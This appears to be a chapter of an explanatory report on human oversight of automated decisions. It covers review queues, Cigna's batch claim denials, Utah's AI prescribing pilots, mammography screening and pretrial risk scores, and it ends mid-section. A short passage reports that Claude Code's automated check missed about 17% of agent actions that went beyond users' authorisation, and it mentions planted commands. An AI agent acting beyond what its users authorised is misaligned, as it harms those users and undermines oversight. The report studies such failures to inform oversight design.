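Letting people adjust a model's forecasts, even slightly, can reduce algorithm aversion. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) asked 288 people to forecast students' ranks in a mathematics test, on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 32% chose to use a model's forecasts when they couldn't change them, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points and 73% when they could change half the forecasts by any amount. Those who chose the model with the 10-point limit moved its forecasts by less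 than 5 points on average. Both groups that could make changes forecast more accurately than the group that couldn't, because more of them used the model. In a later study, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people chose the model.

This remedy suits people who are free to ignore the model. If the bank's analysts already have to use it, letting them adjust its scores may make them happier with it but less accurate, since people often make good forecasts worse by adjusting them.

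**Changes to the interface** are the hardest to judge, because most studies of oversight use artificial tasks and last about an hour. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to examine how people oversee AI in real settings. One exception is *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), which followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides their usual teaching, the tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on what the assistant should have done differently.

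The tutors found the work repetitive and isolating, and they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. The researchers then made six changes to the interface. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing examples made them feel they were working together. But they were still unsure whether their corrections mattered. The lecturer, who wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, used it to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a system in which overseers' reports don't affect what the system does next.

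They studied how the work felt, not how many errors the tutors caught, so the link between better work and better oversight remains an assumption. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar assumption in their proposals. They want developers to add deliberate pauses at important steps and displays that help users understand again what an agent has done. They also want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and have them regularly practise the task itself. The bank could test some of this cheaply by having half its analysts review payments without the model's scores one morning a week, then comparing how many planted frauds each half catches.

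## What does a human in the loop cost in speed and scale?

The time needed for careful review grows with the number of cases. Suppose the bank sends 600 of its 10,000 daily payments to analysts, who spend three minutes on each. That is 30 hours of work a day, so the bank needs five analysts working six hours each. If it grew to 100,000 payments a day and kept the same rules, it would need 50.

### Why queues form before capacity runs out

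Even five analysts are too few in practice. Together they can review 100 payments an hour, which only equals the average arrival rate if the 600 payments come in during the same six hours. But payments arrive irregularly. An analyst who is idle for ten minutes can't use that time later, and a sudden burst leaves a backlog that she needs spare time to clear.

The simplest model in queueing theory has a single reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and reviews that vary in length. If the reviewer can handle μ cases an hour and λ arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to the decision, in hours, is

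1 / (μ − λ)

For an analyst who handles 20 cases an hour, this gives:

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time she is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 19 |

When arrivals rise from 16 to 19 an hour, the average case takes four times as long. At 20 an hour, the backlog keeps growing. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average at 19 arrivals an hour would be shorter, but still about 32 minutes.

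Sharing a queue helps more. If five analysts take cases from one list and 95 arrive every hour, the average time to a decision is about 14 minutes instead of the 60 minutes it takes with separate lists, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog. At 100 an hour, five analysts still fall behind, but adding one more analyst brings the average down to about 5 minutes. Each analyst would then be idle for a sixth of the day, which a manager might mistake for overstaffing.

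Delay matters most when the operator has limited time to object. Suppose a model will block a payment in ten minutes unless an analyst vetoes the block, and a single analyst reviews the cases in order. If 16 cases arrive an hour, about half the blocks take effect before she finishes reviewing them, and if 19 arrive, about 85% do.

### Four ways to reduce the work

The bank can review fewer payments, group them, check a sample or spend less time on each. The hours below are illustrative, except the 15 for sampling, which come from a later calculation.

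| Response | Example | Hours a day | What the bank gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only uncertain cases | 200 payments at 3 minutes | 10 | Any check on payments where the model is confidently wrong |
| Group cases | 100 groups of six payments, at 6 minutes a group | 10 | Attention to differences within a group |
| Audit a sample | 300 payments at 3 minutes | 15 | The chance to stop errors outside the sample |
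| Shorten each review | 600 payments at 1 minute | 10 | Evidence that takes longer to find |

Systems usually send only **uncertain cases** to people for review. Cheng and Cheng argue that people cannot intervene continuously in an agent's work without cancelling the efficiency gains of automation. Selective review saves less work when the system is more cautious. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic renewed existing prescriptions. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, it referred 28% of cases to physicians in its first months, and clinicians considered 69% of those referrals appropriate. The cases left for people are also likely to be harder than average. If the bank's 200 uncertain payments took six minutes each instead of three, reviewing them would take 20 hours instead of 10.

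Grouping cases works when one fact decides all of them. Six payments to the same newly reported account probably deserve the same answer, and an analyst need only investigate the account once. Six payments with similar scores may have nothing else in common, and a mistake about the group is repeated for all six. The bank may also have to hold the first payment until enough others arrive to form a group.

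**Sampling** shows how often the model goes wrong. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that 300 random checks include at least one error is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Conversely, if 300 checks turn up no errors, the bank can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. The same number of checks would be enough for a million payments a day, so this is the only one of the four responses that need not take more human work as volume grows. But if 1% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the sample will contain about three of the 100 errors, and the other 97 will take effect. If the error rate were 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 checks to have the same 95% chance of finding at least one error.

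The calculation also assumes that the analyst recognises every error she sees. If she recognises 90% of them, the chance of finding at least one falls only to 93%. If she recognised just 13.6%, the share of Anthropic's planted commands that testers refused, the chance would fall to 34%.

Shortening reviews slightly can greatly reduce delays, but it can also lead to more mistakes. With 19 arrivals an hour, an analyst who cuts her reviews from 3 minutes to 2.5 reduces the average time to a decision from 60 minutes to 12. For a payment with a 30% probability of fraud, a $4 review by an analyst with a 10% error rate costs the bank an average of $11.40, including the cost of her errors. Halving the review time saves $2, but the saving disappears if her error rate rises above about 12.7%. At 20%, the shorter review costs $16.80, more than the $14 it costs to block such payments without any review.

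### Seconds per case at Cigna

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme case of shortened review at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, an analyst could review the bank's 600 payments in 12 minutes.

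Cigna listed the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told reporters. According to internal records, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months.

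At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. A later ProPublica report, reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group that campaigns for national health insurance, gives Cigna's target for approving expensive treatment in advance as four minutes. At that rate, the same denials would have taken 20,000 hours. Medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job.

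ProPublica's figures also show why a full review would have eliminated the savings. Former executives said that processing a denial in the ordinary way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014, the company considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost.

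Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. If people with valid claims appealed at that rate, at least 950 of every 1,000 wrongful denials would stand. One patient who appealed, himself a physician, had received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that doctors denied claims without examining them. It said it created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. ProPublica's figures don't show how many denials were wrong, since a good list could produce mostly correct ones. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, the signatures added no independent check of the patient's case.

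Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a federal court let part of the case proceed. According to Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge*, the court dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the patients to amend them, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Some patients could still argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests, because their plans required a "medical director" to decide what was medically necessary. Courthouse News reports that unfair-competition claims also survived.

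A ruling at this stage decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In August 2026, the two sides were still gathering evidence. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and the parties had agreed to coordinate witness interviews with a second class action in Connecticut.

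U.S. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna after the report, concerned that policyholders were paying for care their insurance should have covered. California went further. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, but sets no minimum time for the decision.

### Loosening control in stages in Utah

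Operators can begin with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is testing this approach with an AI from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne. The one-year pilot is due to end on October 5, 2027. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from treatment plans approved in advance. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin and does not handle severe acne.

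ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. In the first, which covers 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily afterwards. In the third, a physician checks a sample each week.

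The company's description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), differs on the details. In its account, two physicians independently approve each early prescription. Reviews then take place at least weekly, and in the final stage they cover a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a physician. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

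In Baum and Laux's terms, the physician starts as a gate and moves to asynchronous review once the AI issues prescriptions itself. Throughout, the AI can choose only from a limited set of treatments. In the last stage, this limit does more to prevent serious harm than reviewing a sample of prescriptions could.

The early stages involve few patients, given the conclusions that depend on them. If no serious adverse event occurs among 100 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. Those limits would be alarming for a dangerous drug, but they are easier to accept for creams with a long safety record. The agreement target isn't very demanding, since Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases. Physicians who see the AI's plan before they form their own may also agree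 with it too readily.

A 10% sample also grows with the number of patients. A physician who reviews 100 of 1,000 prescriptions a month would have to review 5,000 if the volume rose to 50,000. A fixed number of random checks would measure the overall error rate about as well at either volume, but it would include few patients from any small group.

Utah used a similar approach in the Doctronic pilot, which covered renewals of 192 drugs. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, reported early results in which clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. In the same presentation, the state asked the board to help evaluate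 about 40 proposals for new pilots. Reducing review in stages saves physicians' time, but for each new pilot somebody would have to design the stages, check the results and decide when to move on.

State approval may not be enough either. Sara Gerke, a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review.

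### Longer runs for coding agents

Approving each of a coding agent's actions can take up a lot of time. In *Running auto mode in production*, written for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that across all use of Claude Code, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check as the default than it did under the previous default. This is the vendor's own figure, and Vorwerck doesn't give the underlying times or say how much more work people finish.

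The gain in finished work is probably much smaller than ninefold when the user is at her desk. An agent that works for 2 minutes and then waits 2 minutes for an answer is working half the time. If it can work for 18 minutes before each 2-minute wait, it is working 90% of the time and gets 1.8 times as much done. The gain is far greater when nobody is there to answer, because a single question can stop the work until morning. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m., producing three proposed code changes. He also runs three or four sessions at once during the day, which would be difficult if each kept asking for permission.

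The automated check also makes errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000, and a slower second check that reduced this to 0.4%. The agent can usually recover from a wrongful block by trying another approach, without waiting for a person. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that the check may be worse than manual review for someone who actually examines every action.

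The engineers Vorwerck interviewed still review some work themselves. One at Gusto, a software company, turns off the automatic mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. The Nuro engineer reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out. They check work where a mistake would be serious or would affect someone else. However, Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these engineers may be more careful than most.

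### Decisions too fast for a person

Hiring more analysts shortens the queue, but each review takes just as long. If the bank promises that instant payments will arrive within ten seconds, a three-minute review can't finish in time, however many analysts are available. Human review is also too slow for a car's emergency braking, and the user can't review an agent's work while asleep. In such cases, people have to set the system's limits beforehand.

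For coding agents, the limits can be simple prohibitions. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents, and leave the rest to the automated check. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it ends the process if its actions are repeatedly blocked, because there is nobody to ask.

To limit the damage the model can do before a person looks, the bank could alert an analyst whenever the model blocks more than 50 payments in an hour. If all 50 were honest, blocking them would have cost $1,000, at $20 each. But a wave of real fraud would also trigger the alert, and if the model then stopped blocking, each missed fraud would cost $200. Blocking is worthwhile when more than one in 11 of the blocked payments is fraudulent, so the bank should probably let the model continue while the analyst checks 20 random blocked payments. That would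 take her an hour and should be enough to distinguish a wave of fraud from a broken model.

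## What has happened where such systems are in use?

Most experiments on human review last about an hour, and the participants have little at stake. Four systems in everyday use provide a different kind of evidence. The US Postal Service's address readers and a breast-screening system in Sweden classify images. The other two systems give risk scores to judges in American courts and to staff at a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania, who then make their own decisions.

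| System | What enters the model | Machine output | What the operator can know besides | Who fixes the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal address reading | A picture of the address | The address, if the program can read it | How people misplace and misspell parts of an address | The program for addresses it can read, a keyer for the rest |
| Breast screening | X-ray images of the breasts | A risk score and marks on suspicious areas | Symptoms the woman has reported | One or two radiologists |
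| Pretrial release | Facts such as age, charges and criminal record | A risk score, usually with a recommendation | Details of the alleged offence and what people say at the hearing | A judge |
| Child-abuse hotline | County records about the family | A risk score | What the caller said | A call screener, sometimes with a supervisor |

### Addresses the machine can't read

Mail sorting uses deferral on a national scale. A sorting machine photographs each address, and a program tries to read it. If the program fails, the picture goes to a Remote Encoding Center, where a worker called a keyer types in what is missing so that the item can continue. Keyers never see the addresses that the program accepts as read, including any it has read wrongly.

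The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union, gives examples of what keyers can work out and the program can't. People abroad put the lines of an address in the wrong order, and a printed label may split a house number across two lines. One envelope was meant for a yellow house opposite a gas station. It had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping somebody there would know the house. Keyers can't work out some addresses either, such as the one on a child's letter to "Grandma".

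Keyers must be able to process an image every 4.1 seconds, and the Postal Service tests their speed and accuracy twice a week. Cigna's doctors spent only a few seconds less on a denial, but the evidence for an insurance claim is in a medical file, whereas nearly everything a keyer needs is in the image.

The Postal Service opened its first center, in Salt Lake City, in 1994 and had 55 within three years, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). By 2014, only the Salt Lake City center was left.

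| Year | Centers | Images a day | People employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 52 million | About 32,000 keyers at the peak |
| 2015 | 1 | 5.5 million | More than 1,600 |
| 2022 | 1 | 3 million | About 870 keyers |
| 2024 | 1 | 2.3 million | More than 730 |

The daily figures for 1997 and 2015 are annual totals of 19 billion and 2 billion images, divided by 365.

USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) attributes the decline to people sending far fewer handwritten letters and to machines that can now read about 99% of addresses, up from less than half in the 1990s. Better recognition alone would have cut the share of addresses left to keyers from more than half to about 1%.

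When machines can already read nearly all the mail, a small improvement greatly reduces the work left for people. Raising the reading rate from 99% to 99.5%, for example, halves the keyers' work. In 2015, machines could read 99% of letters but only about 80% of packages, so packages probably accounted for much of the remaining work.

The Postal Service expected the centers to close. The manager in Wichita, Kansas, whose center was the 54th to close, said that everyone had known from the start that new technology would make them unnecessary. But the Salt Lake City center was supposed to last ten years and has lasted more than thirty. As other centers closed, it took over difficult work from them, such as change-of-address mail. Its manager told The Postal Record that the machines handle the easy mail and leave images that need more time. She told the Tribune that with one center left, "we're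 a single point of failure." Canada Post sent representatives to study the method but decided to require customers to print their addresses instead.

The manager lists "image tagging for artificial intelligence" among the center's tasks, so some of the keyers' knowledge reaches AI models. She doesn't say whether the address a keyer types for an ordinary letter also becomes training data. The published figures don't include the share of mail that goes to the wrong place. The 99% is the share of addresses the machines can read, and some of those readings will be wrong. Such an error usually delays a letter, which may be why the Postal Service can leave so much to the program.

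### One radiologist or two

In European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The second reader finds some cancers that the first misses, but most women have no cancer, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could show which images needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Its developers had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations, including earlier images in which cancers had been visible but missed.

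Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

- One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
- The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program had also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the images without the marks first and then turned them on.
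- The program flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. Radiologists had instructions to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
- A radiologist who was unsure could refer the case to a meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

A radiologist had to be involved in every decision to recall or clear a woman, so every examination had a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The score determined how many radiologists read the examination. Radiologists also considered symptoms, such as a lump the woman had noticed, which were not available to the program. Symptoms led to 169 of the 1,110 recalls in the AI group.

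Results from the first 80,000 women show how well the score separated them:

| Score | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | 2 |

The table slightly overstates the score's accuracy. Examinations with low scores had only one reader, who knew the score was low, and the table omits any cancer that reader missed.

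### What the trial measured

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI group needed 61,248 readings and the other group 109,692, a reduction of 44.2%. Each of the 53,043 examinations in the AI group needed one reading. The 3,800 that scored 10 needed a second, as did 368 that the program had failed to score, and the 2,023 meetings added two readings each. These figures add up to about 61,250, close to the published total.

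Nobody timed the readings. Lång and colleagues assume a radiologist does 50 an hour, and at that rate the difference is about 970 hours of work. The real saving would be smaller if radiologists spent longer on an image when they knew no colleague would look at it.

The radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) compared with 262 (5.0 per 1,000) in the group without AI. The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

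A screening programme should also leave few interval cancers, which appear between screening appointments and tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted these cancers over two years of follow-up. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard double reading group.

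Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found:

AI group: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

two radiologists without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

This difference is statistically significant. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The fall in interval cancers is much less certain. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000, with a margin of error from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The researchers set out to show that screening with AI would produce at most 20% more interval cancers than screening by two radiologists. The trial narrowly showed this, but it did not show that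 the AI prevented any interval cancers.

The two results are also hard to fit together. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more, yet only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. Chance could explain part of the gap. Many of the rest may have been small cancers that a later screening would have found, in which case the women could be treated sooner. Some may never have caused any harm, so treating them would not have helped. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers than the other group, which is reassuring. Only later rounds of screening can settle the question.

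### What the radiologists added

The radiologists often disagreed with the program's most urgent warnings. They recalled only 38.9% of the women it ranked in the highest-risk 1%, although they were told to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

In the results from the first 80,000 women, the program flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 of those had cancer. If the clinic had recalled the other 301 automatically, without a radiologist's decision, and none of them had cancer, false alarms in the AI group would have risen from 617 to 918. Some of the 301 may have had a cancer that appeared later, so the radiologists' decisions not to recall them were probably not all correct.

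In laboratory studies, wrong suggestions from an AI misled even experienced radiologists. The Swedish researchers knew about this risk but tried to use the AI's influence to good effect by showing radiologists its scores. They hoped that a low score would make radiologists slower to raise a false alarm and a high score would make them look harder. The number of false alarms did not change, which suggests that the scores did little harm in that respect. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much, especially once studies have found it safe.

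The program stayed at the same version throughout the trial, so the radiologists' corrections did not change it. The researchers are keeping the images to test later versions against the known outcomes. The radiologists may have learned, since they found out from further tests whether the women they recalled had cancer. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists detected 20% more cancers with AI than without it. Among the remaining 26,000 or so, the detection rate was 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without, a difference of more than 50%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that practice and growing trust in the program might explain the improvement, but the later figures come from only 153 cancers and could be partly due to chance.

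The trial compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it. No group relied on AI alone, so the trial can't show whether radiologists with AI did better than AI by itself. It also can't separate the benefit of the marks from that of the scores. All 16 radiologists worked at one unit, most had long experience, and they used one AI program with one make of X-ray machine. Still, the trial took place within an ordinary screening programme, and only 0.2% of the women invited to take part declined. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have since begun to adopt the method.

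### Judges who see a risk score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. In many courts the judge sees a risk score. A common one, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), adds up points for nine factors to estimate risks such as missing a court date or committing a new offence. The score comes with a recommendation, which the judge is free to reject.

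These scores are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), cites an earlier comparison of six pretrial tools in which a measure called AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that, given one defendant who went on to miss court or be rearrested and another who did not, a tool would rate the first as higher risk between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge with better information therefore has plenty of room to improve on the score.

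Judges often have information that the data lacks. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They fitted large numbers of simple rules to each magistrate's decisions and looked for rulings that none of the rules that fit well could reproduce. These made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. The researchers then read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings and found an explanation for each one: the data contained an error, the defendant had charges in another county, or the magistrate had mentioned a detail that the database had no field for.

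The magistrates may not have used the information well. When two cases were alike on paper, the same magistrate ruled the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger.

It is hard to tell whether a judge who overrides a score has improved on it, because the court can see whether a defendant comes back only if she releases him. Researchers can get around part of this problem where courts assign cases at random, because the defendants a strict judge jails will resemble some of those a lenient colleague releases.

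Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used random assignment to study 62 judges. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. To find out why, the researchers collected details that were in the case reports but not available to the algorithm, such as aggravating circumstances, homelessness, an out-of-state address and a pretrial officer's recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that adding these details made a model better at predicting the successful judges' decisions but worse at predicting those of the others.

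The successful judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who were charged with violence against an adult. The unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is little help in predicting whether a defendant will cause trouble. Both groups could see the additional facts, so they seem to have differed in which facts they gave weight to. But only about six judges (10% of 62) were successful, too few to support a general account of good judgment.

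### Does showing judges the score help?

In a randomised study of 1,891 cases, judges saw the PSA's assessment in some cases and not in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as the first field trial of its kind. When judges saw the PSA, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. They made the mistakes of releasing people who went on to offend and being too strict with people who did not about as often with the PSA as without it. This held for men and women and across racial groups.

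The 70% figure overstates the PSA's influence, since judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a small benefit or harm. If the two groups were equal in size and about 30% of defendants got into trouble, as the review's figures suggest, the study could easily have missed a difference of four percentage points.

Removing the judge might not have helped. In a further analysis of the same trial, the PSA's recommendations alone had a higher error rate than the judges' own decisions, because they would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues reported better results for a different algorithm, a machine-learning model trained on pretrial cases from New York City. In simulations, the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed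 up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The judges had been releasing some very risky defendants because their current charge was minor. However, no court used this model, whereas the randomised trial observed real judges using the PSA.

The two results are compatible. A strong model could outperform most judges even if a weak scoresheet does not, and judges who can ignore either one may end up deciding cases as they did before.

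### Who gets the benefit of an override

Overrides can change who bears the mistakes even if the total number stays the same. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites a study from Kentucky, which introduced a pretrial score to help release more people. Judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Releases did not rise overall, and the racial gap in releases widened.

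In Virginia, where judges were given a risk score to use in sentencing, they gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score. The score also treated youth as a sign of risk, which would have lengthened young people's sentences, but judges often did not follow it. Requiring judges to follow the score would have removed both the racial difference in overrides and the leniency towards young people.

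Judges can also ignore a score. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about a sentencing tool the state introduced in 2020 and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the most controversial parts, leaving a small text box with an instruction to seek "Additional Information" if the person's risk was low or high. The box did not show which. The commission found no effect on sentences in its early data. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk to her, and those who did were probably more familiar with such tools than most, so the others may have paid even less attention.

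Overrides do not correct the score in any of these courts. The PSA's points are fixed, so a judge who has a good reason to depart from them changes the outcome of that case only. Retraining on the judges' decisions would also be risky, because a new model would learn the racial pattern of the overrides along with whatever the better judges knew.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has provided them with a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses the county's records about the people in the household to predict whether the county will later remove the child from home. It doesn't use what the caller told the screener. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default,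 and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. This created a natural test of whether people notice when a machine is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the one shown.

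De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. For example, if two reports both show a score of 15 but one should have shown 8, a screener who weighs the call and the family's history for herself should be more willing to screen out the one with the wrong score, while a screener who simply follows the score will treat them alike. The screeners had not been ignoring the tool, because their decisions had changed after the county introduced it.

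The screeners did better than the physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, who mostly failed to notice that an AI had stopped working. This may be because the screeners had information that the fault did not affect. They could see that an alarming score did not match a mild report, whereas the physicians had only an ambiguous heart sound to compare with the AI's verdict. Doing the job every day may also have helped the screeners. This explanation fits both results, but the two studies differ in so many ways that it remains a guess.

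The study measures whether screeners' decisions moved towards the correct score, which is itself only a prediction, and not whether the children were safe. It also does not show that screeners caught every wrong score. Even so, its findings count somewhat against the view in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) that people cannot reliably do what such policies ask of them.

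A later study of the county's call screeners, cited by Pruss, found that they narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20%, but with the screeners' decisions it was 9%. Screeners said they had considered the family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations. Even with the smaller gap, decisions could have been wrong in both directions, since nobody knows how many children in each group were really in danger.

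The county's model also has a problem that screeners can't correct, though an override can interrupt it in a single case. The model predicts removals, which county staff decide on. If investigators are quicker to remove children from certain families, those families will look riskier in the records, and a model trained on those records will lead to more investigations of them.

### What the better outcomes had in common

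The Swedish trial provides the best evidence of improvement because it had a comparison group and measured cancers as well as workload. The postal system clearly saved labour, though some of the saving came from the decline in handwriting. At the hotline, people partly corrected for a faulty machine. In the courts, the score seems to have had little effect, and some overrides made outcomes worse for Black defendants.

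Both image systems helped mainly by directing people's attention. Keyers see only the addresses the program can't read, and in Sweden the second radiologist sees only the examinations most likely to show cancer. In the courts, a judge still considers every defendant but also receives the system's assessment. The hotline falls between these cases, since a high score changes the default but a screener still handles each call.

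Additional information helped in some places. The screeners had heard the caller, the radiologists knew about symptoms, and the most successful judges paid attention to the circumstances of the offence. But most of the 62 judges had such information too and still did worse than the algorithm. The information has to be relevant, and operators have to know that it is. They are more likely to know if they find out how their earlier cases ended. A radiologist usually learns from further tests, fairly soon, whether a woman she recalled had cancer, but a judge who jails someone because of an out-of-state address will never find out whether he would have come back to court.

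Four cases can't show which of these differences mattered, especially since none of them changed only one feature of the design. Even the Swedish trial introduced the scores, the marks and the single reader together. In the two image systems, the correct answer does not depend on what the operator decides, and that alone might explain why they did better.

The bank has some of the advantages of the image systems, because it can send uncertain payments to its analysts and leave the rest to the model. Like a court, it doesn't automatically learn whether the payments it stopped were legitimate, but it can phone a random sample of the affected customers the next day and ask.

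## Who is accountable when a human has the last word?

When a bank wrongly blocks a payment, the customer may ask who decided. If an analyst confirmed the block, the bank can name her, but that doesn't show whether she could have decided otherwise. She may have had only a minute for the case, seen only a score, and needed a manager's permission to release the money.

Each of these limits occurs in practice. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on a denial, a coding agent's approval prompt may not show what a command will do, and Allegheny County's screeners need a supervisor's approval to overrule a high score.

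### Blame on the nearest person

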